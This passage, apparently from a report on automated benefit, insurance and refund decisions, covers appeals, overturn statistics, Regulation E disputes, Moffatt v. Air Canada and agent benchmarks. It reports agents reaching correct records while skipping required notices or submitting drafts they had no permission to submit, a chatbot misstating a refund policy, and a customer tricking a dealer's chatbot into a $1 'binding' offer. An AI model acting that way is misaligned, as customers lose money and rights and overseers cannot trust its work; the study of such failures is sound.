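An insurer could also limit the model to recording a finding on each condition in the policy, with the document that supports it, and use a written rule to turn those findings into a decision. The letter would then report the findings the rule used. The model could still make a biased finding about how long the leak lasted, but Brandt would know which finding to challenge, and correcting it would change the result. This design suits a fourteen-day exclusion much better than a decision about how much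 help someone needs to live at home, which is hard to reduce to a list of conditions.

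## Appeals and the correction of errors

Specific reasons for a decision are of little use to a claimant if nobody can change it. When Helen Brandt complained, her insurer ran the same file through the same software, which was unlikely to help her.

An effective appeal needs a new decision-maker who can look at new evidence. Under the ERISA rules for American employer health plans, the person who decides an appeal cannot be the person who refused the claim or that person's subordinate, and must give the refusal no weight. The plan must consider anything the member sends, including documents it did not have when it refused the claim.

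Claimants also need a deadline they can meet. Members of employer health plans have 180 days to appeal. A Medicare Advantage patient in a nursing facility may get only two days' notice that her insurer will stop paying, and must ask for a fast review by noon on the day before payment ends. A patient who is ill or confused can easily miss that deadline. Since 2025 the independent reviewer has accepted late requests, though the patient may have to pay for her care while she waits.

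Whether benefits continue during an appeal may matter most to people without savings. *Goldberg* required a hearing before welfare stopped, and Medicaid benefits generally continue if the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect. But the state may reclaim what it paid during the appeal if the person loses, which probably deters some people with good cases.

A successful appeal should also lead the agency to correct the system that made the mistake. If a tribunal finds that software misread one woman's payslip, the agency should look for everyone else with the same kind of payslip. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate of challenges may mean that a system needs to be redesigned or retired.

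### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults aged 18 to 59 who cannot support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to some eight million people. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, described how the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) decides who qualifies:

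1. A person applies online and answers questions about how they support themselves and what money they received last month.
2. Software looks for the person in government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid.
3. It checks with the person's bank how much money came into their account that month. If the total exceeds R624, SASSA refuses the grant.
4. If the databases and the bank disagree, the bank's figure prevails.

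SASSA repeats the checks every month. Both sides in the case accepted that the databases were unreliable, because they still listed people who had left a job or a course. The bank check errs by counting every deposit as income. If a woman's sister sends her R700 to buy school uniforms for the sister's children, the bank reports the deposit accurately, but SASSA still refuses the grant.

In April 2022 new rules required people to apply online and gave the bank check priority. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. The checks don't explain all of this fall, because the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 that month. It raised the limit to R624 later that year.

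#### An appeal without evidence

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but could not add to the evidence SASSA had received with the application. The application form had no place to upload additional evidence either, so the woman with the uniform money had no way to submit her sister's message explaining the deposit.

The tribunal instead checked the databases again. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, argued that applicants learn why SASSA refused them and can have the relevant database corrected before the tribunal checks it. This might help someone the unemployment insurance fund still lists by mistake, if the fund acts quickly. It does not help someone refused over a bank deposit, because the bank's record is already correct. Twala thought it absurd to make applicants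 responsible for updating the government's own databases.

Few appeals succeed. The Citizen reported in 2024 that the Department of Social Development had approved roughly 112,000 of some 10 million appeals in a year. The department called this about 2%, though it is nearer 1%. Its director of appeals said most people now realised that appealing might not help them. The tribunal has also struggled to keep up. A 2022 parliamentary reply reproduced by People's Assembly shows that it had decided 516,442 of almost 3.6 million appeals, although most of the rest were still within its 90-day limit.

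Jason Brickhill, the lawyer for the two organisations that brought the case, told the appeal court that the tribunal was refusing 99% of about a million appeals a month, which he called a "massive red flag". That refusal rate is a reason to investigate, but appeals are free, so many appellants may have had too much income to qualify. The procedure is stronger evidence of a problem, because a tribunal that sees the same data as the software will repeat most of its mistakes, whatever share of appellants deserve to win.

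#### The ruling and the government's appeal

The government conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow. It argued that a wider one, with new evidence and a complete rehearing, would correct mistaken refusals, so the court could leave the automated checks alone. Twala disagreed, partly because applicants would have to wait too long. This seems right for a grant that people spend on food. A 90-day wait costs an eligible person three months of payments, and many people who would win never appeal.

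In January 2025 the judge declared both automated checks invalid and ordered the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) to accept applications at its offices. He also allowed appellants to submit new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the regulation that said they "may not" do so. His order did not change the separate rule that people must lodge appeals online.

The National Treasury had argued that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud, and that no other method could establish people's income as reliably as the bank check. It estimated that ignoring gifts and loans would cost up to R60 billion a year. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but found that the government intended these to reduce the number of recipients and save money. However, his remedy was broad, and without either check SASSA would depend largely on what applicants say about themselves.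 The organisations had proposed a fallback in which SASSA would disregard the bank results only until it fixed specific defects, such as counting the same money twice within a household. That would have protected eligible people and kept some defence against false claims.

Twala himself allowed the government to appeal because he considered the case complex and serious, according to *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025). An appeal normally suspends an order in South Africa, so the changes he ordered have not taken effect. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government is waiting for the judgment before it finalises a permanent replacement for the grant. The Institute for Economic Justice,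 one of the two organisations suing, alleges in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the Treasury has pressed SASSA to extend similar checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people.

At the hearing, van Eeden warned of "administrative paralysis" if people had to process the applications (Damons, 2026, *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Checking all of the roughly 15 million people on the system every month, at ten minutes each, would take more than 15,000 full-time staff, so he is surely right about first decisions. A million appeals a month would need about a thousand. That is still a large office, but the grant pays out some R36 billion a year, and SASSA would receive fewer appeals if it stopped relying on records it knew to be out of date.

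### What overturn rates can prove

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, examined requests for prior authorization, an insurer's approval before treatment, in the United States. In 2024 insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed. These reversals, about 380,000 in total, made up 9% of all refusals.

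Newer figures cover more kinds of plan because a 2024 federal rule required insurers to publish the data. The denial rates below come from LeadingAge and the overturn rates from MedCity News (2026), both reporting KFF's analysis.

| Plans in 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid plans run by private insurers | 14% | 47% |
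| Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The apparent fall in Medicare Advantage's overturn rate, from 81% to 67%, may not be real, since the two figures come from different reporting systems. The 2025 data cover 14 companies. Healthcare Dive notes that insurers have to report only percentages, not totals or a breakdown by type of care. Employer plans are missing altogether. Federal law requires them to report claim denials, but the government hasn't yet implemented that requirement for them, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*.

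As with the 90% figure for nH Predict, a high overturn rate doesn't show that most refusals are wrong. Consider 1,000 refusals, of which patients appeal 100 and win 80. If the other 900 contain errors at the same rate, 720 more patients should have won. But patients don't appeal at random, and very different systems can produce the same figures:

- At one insurer, 200 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong. Patients appeal 40% of the wrong ones and 2.5% of the correct ones. That makes 80 good appeals and 20 bad ones, and leaves 120 errors uncorrected.
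- At another, 800 are wrong, and patients appeal 10% of refusals whether or not they are wrong. That also makes 80 good appeals and 20 bad ones, but it leaves 720 errors uncorrected.

If a is the share of refusals that people appeal, r the share of those that are wrong, and u the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong, then

share of all refusals that are wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Here a × r is 8%. The appeal figures contain no information about u, which could be anything from zero to one, so the overall error rate could be anything from 8% to 98%.

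Appeal outcomes also aren't a fully reliable guide to whether the original refusals were wrong. KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has since sent a missing document, in which case the insurer may have decided correctly on the information it had. If the insurer never asked for the document, however, it failed to investigate properly. Conversely, the South African tribunal can uphold a refusal that is wrong.

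Differences in overturn rates between insurers are hard to interpret for the same reasons. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may make more mistakes or be more willing to correct them. An insurer could also lower its overturn rate by rejecting valid appeals.

To estimate u, reviewers have to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If they checked 100 of the 900 and found 12 wrong, the best estimate would be 108 errors among the 900. The plausible range would be roughly 50 to 165, which is still imprecise but rules out 720 errors.

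For a 2022 report, inspectors at the US Department of Health and Human Services reviewed a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Of the refused requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. In 2019, insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed, so the overturn rate greatly exaggerated how often insurers were wrong, at least by the inspectors' standard. Even so, if the same 13% rate held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused more than half a million requests that year.

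### AI on both sides of an appeal

In 2024 Nevada agreed to pay Google about $1.4 million for a tool to help decide unemployment appeals. A referee holds a hearing where the worker and former employer can give evidence. The tool then analyses the transcript, compares the case with state law and earlier decisions, and drafts a ruling for the referee. Officials wanted to clear a backlog from the pandemic and expected drafting to take minutes instead of hours.

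The main safeguard is that a referee must review every draft before the state issues it. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told the news site Gizmodo that the state would save the time it hoped for only if that review was cursory. This may be too pessimistic, because a referee who has just heard the witnesses can check a draft faster than she could write one. But the objection is strong if referees are under pressure to clear a backlog, or sign drafts weeks after the hearing. Factual mistakes would be especially serious, because Nevada's courts generally accept the agency's factual findings if some evidence supports them.

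In 2024, officials described speed as the benefit of the AI drafts, but speed doesn't show whether the drafts are accurate. Federal law entitles people refused unemployment benefits to a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal, and states already score samples of their appeal decisions for quality. Nevada could publish those scores separately for decisions with and without an AI draft. It could also have referees record their findings and the outcome before they see the draft, so that the model would only write up decisions referees had already made.

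Claimants use AI too, and they have good reason to. Landau and colleagues note that people on low incomes find it especially hard to contest decisions, since few can pay a lawyer and free legal services have very limited capacity. A language model can explain a refusal letter, identify the rule and draft a reply in a few minutes at almost no cost. Claimable, an American company that charges about $40 to prepare a health insurance appeal, has said that more than 80% of its appeals succeed. In Medicare Advantage, 81% of all appeals succeeded in 2024. The comparison isn't exact, because Claimable's customers have different plans and conditions. Only a trial that offered the help to randomly chosen patients could show how much it adds.

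A well-written letter can't make up for missing evidence. It can also contain invented cases or policy clauses, which waste the tribunal's time and damage the claimant's credibility. In a 2025 Australian employment case, *Deysel v Electra Lift Co*, a man used ChatGPT to prepare a dismissal claim that was more than two years late and had no real prospect of success. Today's models make fewer such mistakes, but a claimant should still check the deadline and every citation.

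Easier appeals will also change the statistics. If Medicare Advantage patients had appealed half of their refusals in 2024 instead of 11.5%, insurers would have had about two million appeals to decide, more than four times as many as they received. The overturn rate would probably fall as more people with weaker cases appealed, and an insurer could present that as an improvement in its first decisions even if they had not changed. Insurers would be tempted to use AI to answer the extra appeals. Using it to grant appeals would be reasonable, but if the same model refuses both the claim and the appeal, the patient hasn't had a new decision-maker.

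### More appeals or better quality control

Jerry Mashaw, who criticised the *Mathews* test for ignoring dignity, also argued in the 1970s that hearings were a poor way to make welfare decisions accurate. He preferred quality control, in which an agency checks random samples of its decisions, looks for the causes of errors and corrects them. This helps people who would never appeal and also finds claims the agency should have refused. Some American programmes already do this. States must check samples of their SNAP decisions, and officials know from these checks, as they could not from appeals alone, that so many of the 2022 denials were faulty.

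Quality control also uses staff time well when an error is common. An agency might refuse 20,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them because of a software fault. If 10% of those 2,000 people appeal and win, and each appeal takes three hours, the agency spends 600 hours correcting 200 cases. Checking 400 random refusals for an hour each takes 400 hours and should turn up about 40 cases with the same fault. The agency can then fix the software and reopen all 2,000 cases.

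When an error is rare, however, appeals can be more likely than a random sample to reveal it. If the fault affects only 20 people, a random sample of 400 has about a one in three chance of including any of them. If each of the 20 has a 10% chance of appealing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Someone who appeals is also likely to know something that isn't in the file, which a reviewer working only from the file will miss.

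Another weakness of quality control is that the agency usually checks its own decisions. Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where staff reviewed a random sample of about 5% of draft decisions before the board issued them. The reviewed decisions did no better than the others when veterans appealed to a court. Ho and colleagues thought the programme defined error too narrowly, which gave the board a misleadingly high accuracy score without improving its decisions. An outside body should therefore set the standard or repeat some of the checks.

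Quality control can't replace the right to appeal. An error rate of only 3% doesn't answer the complaint of a claimant who has lost her rent money, and the law in most countries entitles her to an answer. But encouraging more people to appeal is an expensive way to deal with a fault that the agency could correct for everyone. Under Robodebt, the government treated each appeal as a separate matter and kept averaging incomes long after the tribunal began rejecting the method.

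To avoid this, an appeals office could record the cause of every reversal and send it to whoever maintains the software. If the cause might affect other people, the agency would have to search for them and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did this after finding that it had underpaid state pensions, mostly to women. It identified over £700 million owed to more than 100,000 people. But British law can limit such corrections. When a court finds in a test case that the department has misread the law, people who did not appeal can generally get the right amount only from the date of the ruling. The rule protects public money, but it also lets the department save money by defending a mistake for longer.

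## Refunds and payment disputes handled by companies

A shop or airline that refuses a refund rarely owes the customer a fair procedure, even though the customer may have a strong right to the money. In Britain, for example, customers can reject faulty goods under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, and separate regulations generally give them 14 days to cancel an online purchase. But these laws determine only whether the shop owes a refund. If it doesn't, it can usually refuse without hearing the customer's case, giving reasons or offering an appeal.

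American law mostly lets shops set their own refund terms for goods that work. In California, a shop that doesn't offer a full refund, credit or exchange for at least seven days must display its policy. If it doesn't, customers get 30 days to return what they bought.

This is defensible because a dissatisfied customer can shop elsewhere, unlike a welfare recipient, and because a hearing over a $30 kettle would cost more than the refund. The argument is weaker for someone who has already paid an airline $1,600, since flying with a competitor next time won't get her money back. But if she disputes the payment with her bank, American law sets detailed deadlines for how the bank must handle it.

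### One disputed debit under Regulation E

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, issues Regulation E under a 1978 statute. It covers debit cards, cash machines, direct deposits and most other electronic payments to or from consumers' accounts. Suppose Helen Brandt's bank statement shows a $480 debit card purchase in a furniture shop 900 miles away, which she has never visited. She telephones the bank on Monday 1 June 2026, and an AI agent answers. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, the dispute should go like this:

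1. Notice. Brandt must report the payment within 60 days after the bank sent the statement. She has to identify her account and say why she thinks the payment is wrong. The bank may require her to confirm this in writing within 10 business days, but only if the agent tells her so during the call and gives her the address.
2. Investigation. The bank must start promptly, without waiting for her letter. For a purchase in a shop, it has to verify the transaction details, for instance by requesting the sales receipt.
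3. Provisional credit. The bank has until 15 June to decide. If it needs longer, it must put the money back in her account by then, tell her within two business days and let her spend it. It may hold back up to $50 if it has reason to believe that the payment was unauthorised.
4. Decision. The bank then has until 30 August, 90 days after the call. For many other kinds of payment the limit is 45 days.
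5. Result. If Brandt is right, the bank must correct the error within one business day of deciding so. If it finds no error, it must explain its findings in writing and tell her that she can ask for the documents it relied on. Either way, it must report the result within three business days of finishing.
6. Reversal. If the bank takes the credit back, it must tell her the date and amount. For five business days it must also honour cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without overdraft charges.

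The bank also has the burden of proof. *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025) explains that a bank must treat a payment as unauthorised if it can't show that the customer authorised it.

Like the hearing in *Goldberg*, the provisional credit protects someone who may need the money before anyone has decided her case. It also gives the bank a reason to investigate quickly. But a dishonest customer can dispute a purchase she made, spend the credit and abandon the account, and the bank passes that cost on to its other customers.

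### What an agent could leave out

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents in customer service, describes two agents that file identical payment disputes. An agent can file the dispute just by recording the right customer, payment, amount and reason, but one of the two also tells the customer to confirm her dispute in writing.

Because of that omission, Brandt could be without the $480 from mid-June to the end of August. A bank need not give provisional credit if it requires written confirmation and doesn't receive it in time. The bank shouldn't be able to rely on this exception if it never told her about the requirement, but its system may record only that no letter arrived.

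The initial dispute record could be equally correct if the bank let an agent handle the rest of the case and it skipped any of these steps:

| Step skipped | What Brandt could lose |
|---|---|
| Telling her to confirm in writing, and where | The provisional credit |
| Starting the investigation before her letter arrives | Time, and perhaps evidence such as the shop's camera footage |
| Telling her about the provisional credit | The use of money she doesn't know she has |
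| Verifying the transaction details | The refund, if the bank refuses it without evidence |
| Explaining a refusal in writing and offering the documents | The chance to find the bank's mistake |
| Telling her that the bank is taking the credit back | The chance to cover her payments in time |

Human staff skip steps too. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* (Sonbuchner, 2025), a review by a Federal Reserve examiner, reports that some banks gave provisional credit late or not at all, and some sent letters that didn't match what they did with the money. Banks also can't require customers to file a police report or try to settle with the merchant before an investigation starts. A language model agent could easily get this wrong, because "contact the merchant first" is common consumer advice. The agent may suggest contacting the merchant, but the bank can't delay its investigation until the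 customer does so.

An agent can also fail to recognise a dispute. If Brandt asks for information about a payment to find out whether it is a mistake, her question counts as notice of an error and the deadlines start. An agent that answers helpfully but logs nothing will miss those deadlines.

The 60-day limit is also easy to misapply. In an example from Sonbuchner, a man loses his card on 1 January and notices that day. A thief spends $400 on 2 January and $600 on 6 January. On 5 February the bank sends a statement showing both payments. The thief spends another $800 on 10 April, and the man reports the loss on 30 April. He is too late to require the usual investigation of the January payments, but a separate rule caps his liability for them at $500. He therefore bears that $500 and the full $800 from April, or $1,300 of the $1,800. If an agent told him only that he was out of time, he would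 lose the other $500, which the bank should bear.

Mistakes can hurt the bank too. Once it has told a customer that a provisional credit is final, it generally can't reverse the credit, even if it later learns that the shop had already refunded her. An agent who says this too early could therefore cost the bank $480. A bank that follows the whole procedure doesn't have to consider the same dispute again, but if it skipped a step, Brandt could argue that it must reconsider.

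### The rule and its enforcement in 2026

The procedure itself appears stable. *Current Proposed and Final Rules*, a list in the Federal Reserve System's Consumer Compliance Outlook, shows no amendment to Regulation E.

Federal enforcement is less certain. In December 2024 the CFPB sued three large banks and the operator of the payment network Zelle. According to Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review Payments*, the agency alleged that customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years and that the banks had not reasonably investigated error notices. It dropped the case in March 2025 under new leadership. It has since committed to avoiding "novel legal theories", according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*. House Republicans also want to rewrite the agency's powers and funding, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision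 and Enforcement Rules* (2026) reported in September.

Existing law is enough to punish a bank for missing a ten-day deadline. Bank examiners can still check for such failures, and customers can sue. But the CFPB is probably less of a threat to banks than it was in 2024.

The scope of Regulation E is also in dispute. Courts have traditionally treated wire transfers as outside it, but in May, Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire Transfers* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court was considering whether it partly covers those that consumers start online. An agent may therefore need to identify the type of payment before telling a customer what procedure she is entitled to.

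### Credit cards

Credit card disputes come under Regulation Z, which gives customers more help with refunds. It treats a charge for goods that never arrived as a billing error. Regulation E doesn't cover a purchase that the customer authorised but the shop failed to deliver, so someone who paid by debit card would have to rely on the shop or on the card network's private rules for reversing payments.

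Under Regulation Z, the customer can withhold the disputed amount while the card issuer investigates, so a provisional credit isn't needed. The issuer must finish within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. The customer must give notice in writing within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. If she only telephones, she may not have these rights even if the agent logs her dispute correctly, so a careful agent would tell her to write as well.

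### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about its reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing a refund form. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the lower fare within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund because Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure.

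Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". (The airline often gets the blame for that phrase about a separate entity, but it was the tribunal member's paraphrase.)

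Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website. The airline had to take reasonable care that its statements to customers were accurate, and he found that it had not. It also had not explained why customers should trust the web page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms failed because it never produced them.

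He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which with interest and fees came to C$812.02. Because he set out his calculation, readers can see that it contains two errors. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and one of the reduced fares should be C$464.23, not C$474.23. By his own method, Moffatt should have received C$20 more.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought the decision analysed the problem only superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

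Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness, but the main gap in Rivers's decision is that it hardly discusses how Air Canada built or checked its chatbot, because the airline offered no evidence about it. A company that tested its AI agent thoroughly and corrected errors within hours could argue that a rare false statement wasn't negligent. That argument would help much less under consumer laws that prohibit misleading statements whether or not the business was careless.

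### What British regulators expect

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law, has already rejected the kind of defence Air Canada used. It told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

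The guidance gives the example of an agent that handles refund requests. The business should train it on customers' statutory rights and on the business's own terms, such as an extended returns period. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's conversations and check that its decisions reflect the type of request, the time limits and the amount due. If the agent repeatedly fails to apply the extended returns period, the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions.

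This should reduce mistakes, but it doesn't give individual customers a right to reasons or to a new decision-maker. Britain's data protection safeguards for automated decisions probably wouldn't help with an ordinary refund either, because they apply only to significant decisions. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, acknowledges that opaque decisions make it harder for people to seek redress.

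The CMA can now impose fines without going to court. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA has opened 20 investigations under its new powers and, since April 2026, has imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. The AI-related investigation it describes concerns how Microsoft told subscribers about changes that included its Copilot features. Because that dispute is over marketing, it won't settle how carefully a company must supervise a refund agent.

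Customers are also starting to use their own AI agents. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by four British regulators, sets out how existing law applies to these agents. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, CMA (2026) said that an agent's terms should match its marketing and contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA.

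The terms matter because payment law may not help the customer. Regulation E generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave her card details to whoever made it and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting their payments. If Brandt lets a personal agent use her card and it buys the wrong sofa, her bank could argue that she authorised the purchase. She would then depend on the shop's returns policy or on the agent's supplier.

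### When a refund policy binds the company

A company that promises to follow a procedure can be legally bound by that promise, even if no other law requires the procedure. Suppose a shop's terms of sale say that a manager will review any refused refund within 14 days. If software both refuses a request and reviews the refusal, the shop has broken its contract, even if it owed the customer no refund. The families suing UnitedHealth rely on a similar promise that physicians would decide their claims.

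Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act, what a business tells a customer about a service becomes part of the contract if she takes it into account when deciding to buy. A British passenger in Moffatt's position could therefore sue for breach of contract without proving carelessness. But any qualification the business gave on the same occasion also counts, so an airline would argue that the linked page corrected the chatbot. That argument seems weak when the chatbot's answer was clear and the customer had to follow a link to find the correction.

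Companies can limit what they promise. "We aim to reply within 14 days" commits a shop to very little, and a shop can change its policy for future purchases. A customer who wasn't owed a refund may also struggle to prove that a broken promise of review caused her any loss. A regulator doesn't need to prove a loss, since advertising a review that never happens can mislead customers whether or not they lose money.

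Internal rules are different, because customers don't know about them. If a shop instructs its agent to send refunds above $200 to a manager and the agent approves $300 itself, the shop's controls have failed, but a court would probably let an honest customer keep the money. A court would be less sympathetic to a customer who had tricked the agent. In December 2023, a man persuaded a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet for $1 and to call the offer legally binding. He would have had great difficulty arguing that he reasonably believed the offer was genuine.

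## How well AI agents follow required procedures

Developers usually test a customer-service agent by checking the records it leaves behind. Both agents in the Regulation E example would pass such a test because they filed identical disputes, but only one gave the required notice about written confirmation.

Checking only the final records can't show whether an agent performed a step that leaves no mark on them. The score also depends on which cases the tester chose. Suppose a shop tests an agent on 100 refund requests, of which 90 are eligible, and the agent approves all of them without checking eligibility. It scores 90%. If only 60% of real requests are eligible, the same agent will be wrong 40% of the time, which the test score didn't reveal. A tester who looked for the eligibility check would have found it missing in all 100 cases.

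The solution is to give each run two verdicts. The outcome verdict is whether the final records match the expected result. The process verdict is whether the agent took every required step, in the required order, and did nothing forbidden. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail,

success = outcome × process

false-pass = outcome × (1 − process)

A false-pass is a run that an outcome-only test would count as a success. Older tests often can't identify these runs. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) adds its own compliance labels to runs from τ³-bench, part of a well-known family of customer-service tests, because the existing checks did not show that an agent had followed every applicable policy.

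### Outcome and process in six regulated fields

Yu and colleagues released CXBench in October 2026 to measure both verdicts. They extracted 55 obligations from published regulations and merged the duplicates, which left 53 rule cards. Each card cites a rule, states when it applies, and describes the evidence in the trace that would show the agent followed it. For example, the card for written confirmation requires the agent to give the notice before asking the customer to approve the dispute.

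The test has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, insurance, healthcare, telecommunications, utilities and government benefits. A run goes like this:

1. A language model plays the customer, using a private list of facts.
2. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and drafts the action, such as a dispute or a payment arrangement.
3. The simulated customer confirms the draft if its details match the private facts.
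4. The surrounding software submits the confirmed draft.
5. A program compares the final records with the expected result, which gives the outcome verdict.
6. Another program checks the trace for the order of steps and for actions the agent had no permission to take. A second language model, the judge, works through a checklist of things that depend on wording, such as whether the agent promised a result it couldn't guarantee. The run passes on process only if neither finds a failure.

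Yu and colleagues ran seven models once on each task, for 840 runs in total. The agents reached the right outcome in 582 runs (69.3%), but also followed the required procedure in only 116 (13.8% of all runs). The other 466 runs with the right outcome, about four in five, were false-passes because the agent didn't follow the procedure.

| Field (140 runs each) | Outcome passed | Both passed |
|---|---|---|
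| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

In government benefits, the agents got the right result in 118 of 140 runs and followed the procedure in six of those 118. In insurance, they got the right result in 113 runs and followed the procedure in 25 of those.

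In one insurance run, an example of a false pass, GPT-5.4 mini had to request a review of a possible total loss. It read the policy summary, checked the risk, drafted the request and gave the required notices. It then corrected the draft, the customer confirmed the new version, and the software submitted it with the right details. But the agent never checked whether the person reporting the claim had authority to do so, and it did not properly carry the notices over to the corrected draft.

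The choice of measure also affects which model looks best. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs. On both measures together, GLM-5.1 scored 21.7%, the highest of the seven, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 13.3%. (With only 120 tasks per model, chance could explain part of that gap.)

#### What the 13.8% means

A score of 13.8% doesn't mean that the agents ignored most of their duties. One failed item of any severity is enough to fail a run. If a task has n required steps and the agent performs each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, then

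share of runs with no procedural failure = qⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a failure in only 36% of runs. At 90% per step, it will do so in 12%. Whether a failure matters to the customer depends on which step the agent missed. Making two lookups in the wrong order may not affect her, but omitting the notice about written confirmation may leave her without her money for weeks.

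A false-pass also doesn't show that anyone broke the law, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Some of their requirements come from companies' own workflows. In insurance, the agent had to read the policy summary before checking the reporter's authority, an order that the cited regulations don't expressly require. Agents failed this requirement in 47 of the 466 false-passes. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the team turned regulations into checks.

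The results also depend heavily on the AI judge, which was the only part of the grading to reject 329 of the 466 false-passes. One expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with the judge's process verdict on 106 (88.3%). The expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fails but only 23 of its 33 passes. The judge was therefore slightly too lenient overall, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the low scores. However, the team had used the same 120 runs to refine the judge, and all of them came from one agent model, so its accuracy on new runs could be lower. When a different model, GPT-6 Astra, judged 720 of the runs again, the share that passed both verdicts rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%.

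#### Who submits the final action

Normally in CXBench, the software submits the draft and the agent can't. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 submit drafts itself, the share of runs that passed both verdicts fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. This seems a strong argument for not letting agents take the final action.

But the scoring rules still included a ban on direct submission, along with related checks, so agents failed for submitting drafts themselves even though the experiment allowed it. Without those checks, the agent passed 22 of 120 tasks when it submitted drafts itself and 25 when the software did, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper's account of the comparison is also hard to follow, because it describes both versions as using the same recorded runs but gives them different outcome rates, 64.2% and 67.5%.

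Separate submission may still be worthwhile because it guarantees that the customer has approved the details before anything happens, however the agent behaves. But the experiment doesn't show that separate submission makes agents better at their other duties.

### Newer models and longer cases

Stronger models have appeared since CXBench, which tested seven. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the work of a patient advocate, who helps a patient obtain care that a clinician has recommended. For example, an advocate might have to find out which insurer pays for a walker, get the walker prescribed and order it from a supplier.

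The test has 47 simulated cases, each based on a real one that expert advocates had reviewed. The agent begins with a short brief and a few contacts, and has to find everything else by asking clinics, insurers and suppliers. Software checks each action when the agent takes it, without an AI judge. To pass, a run must meet four conditions:

- the agent reaches every required outcome;
- it has permission for each protected action, such as sending a patient's records to a clinic;
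- it has confirmed every fact it uses with a suitable source;
- it does nothing that the case prohibits.

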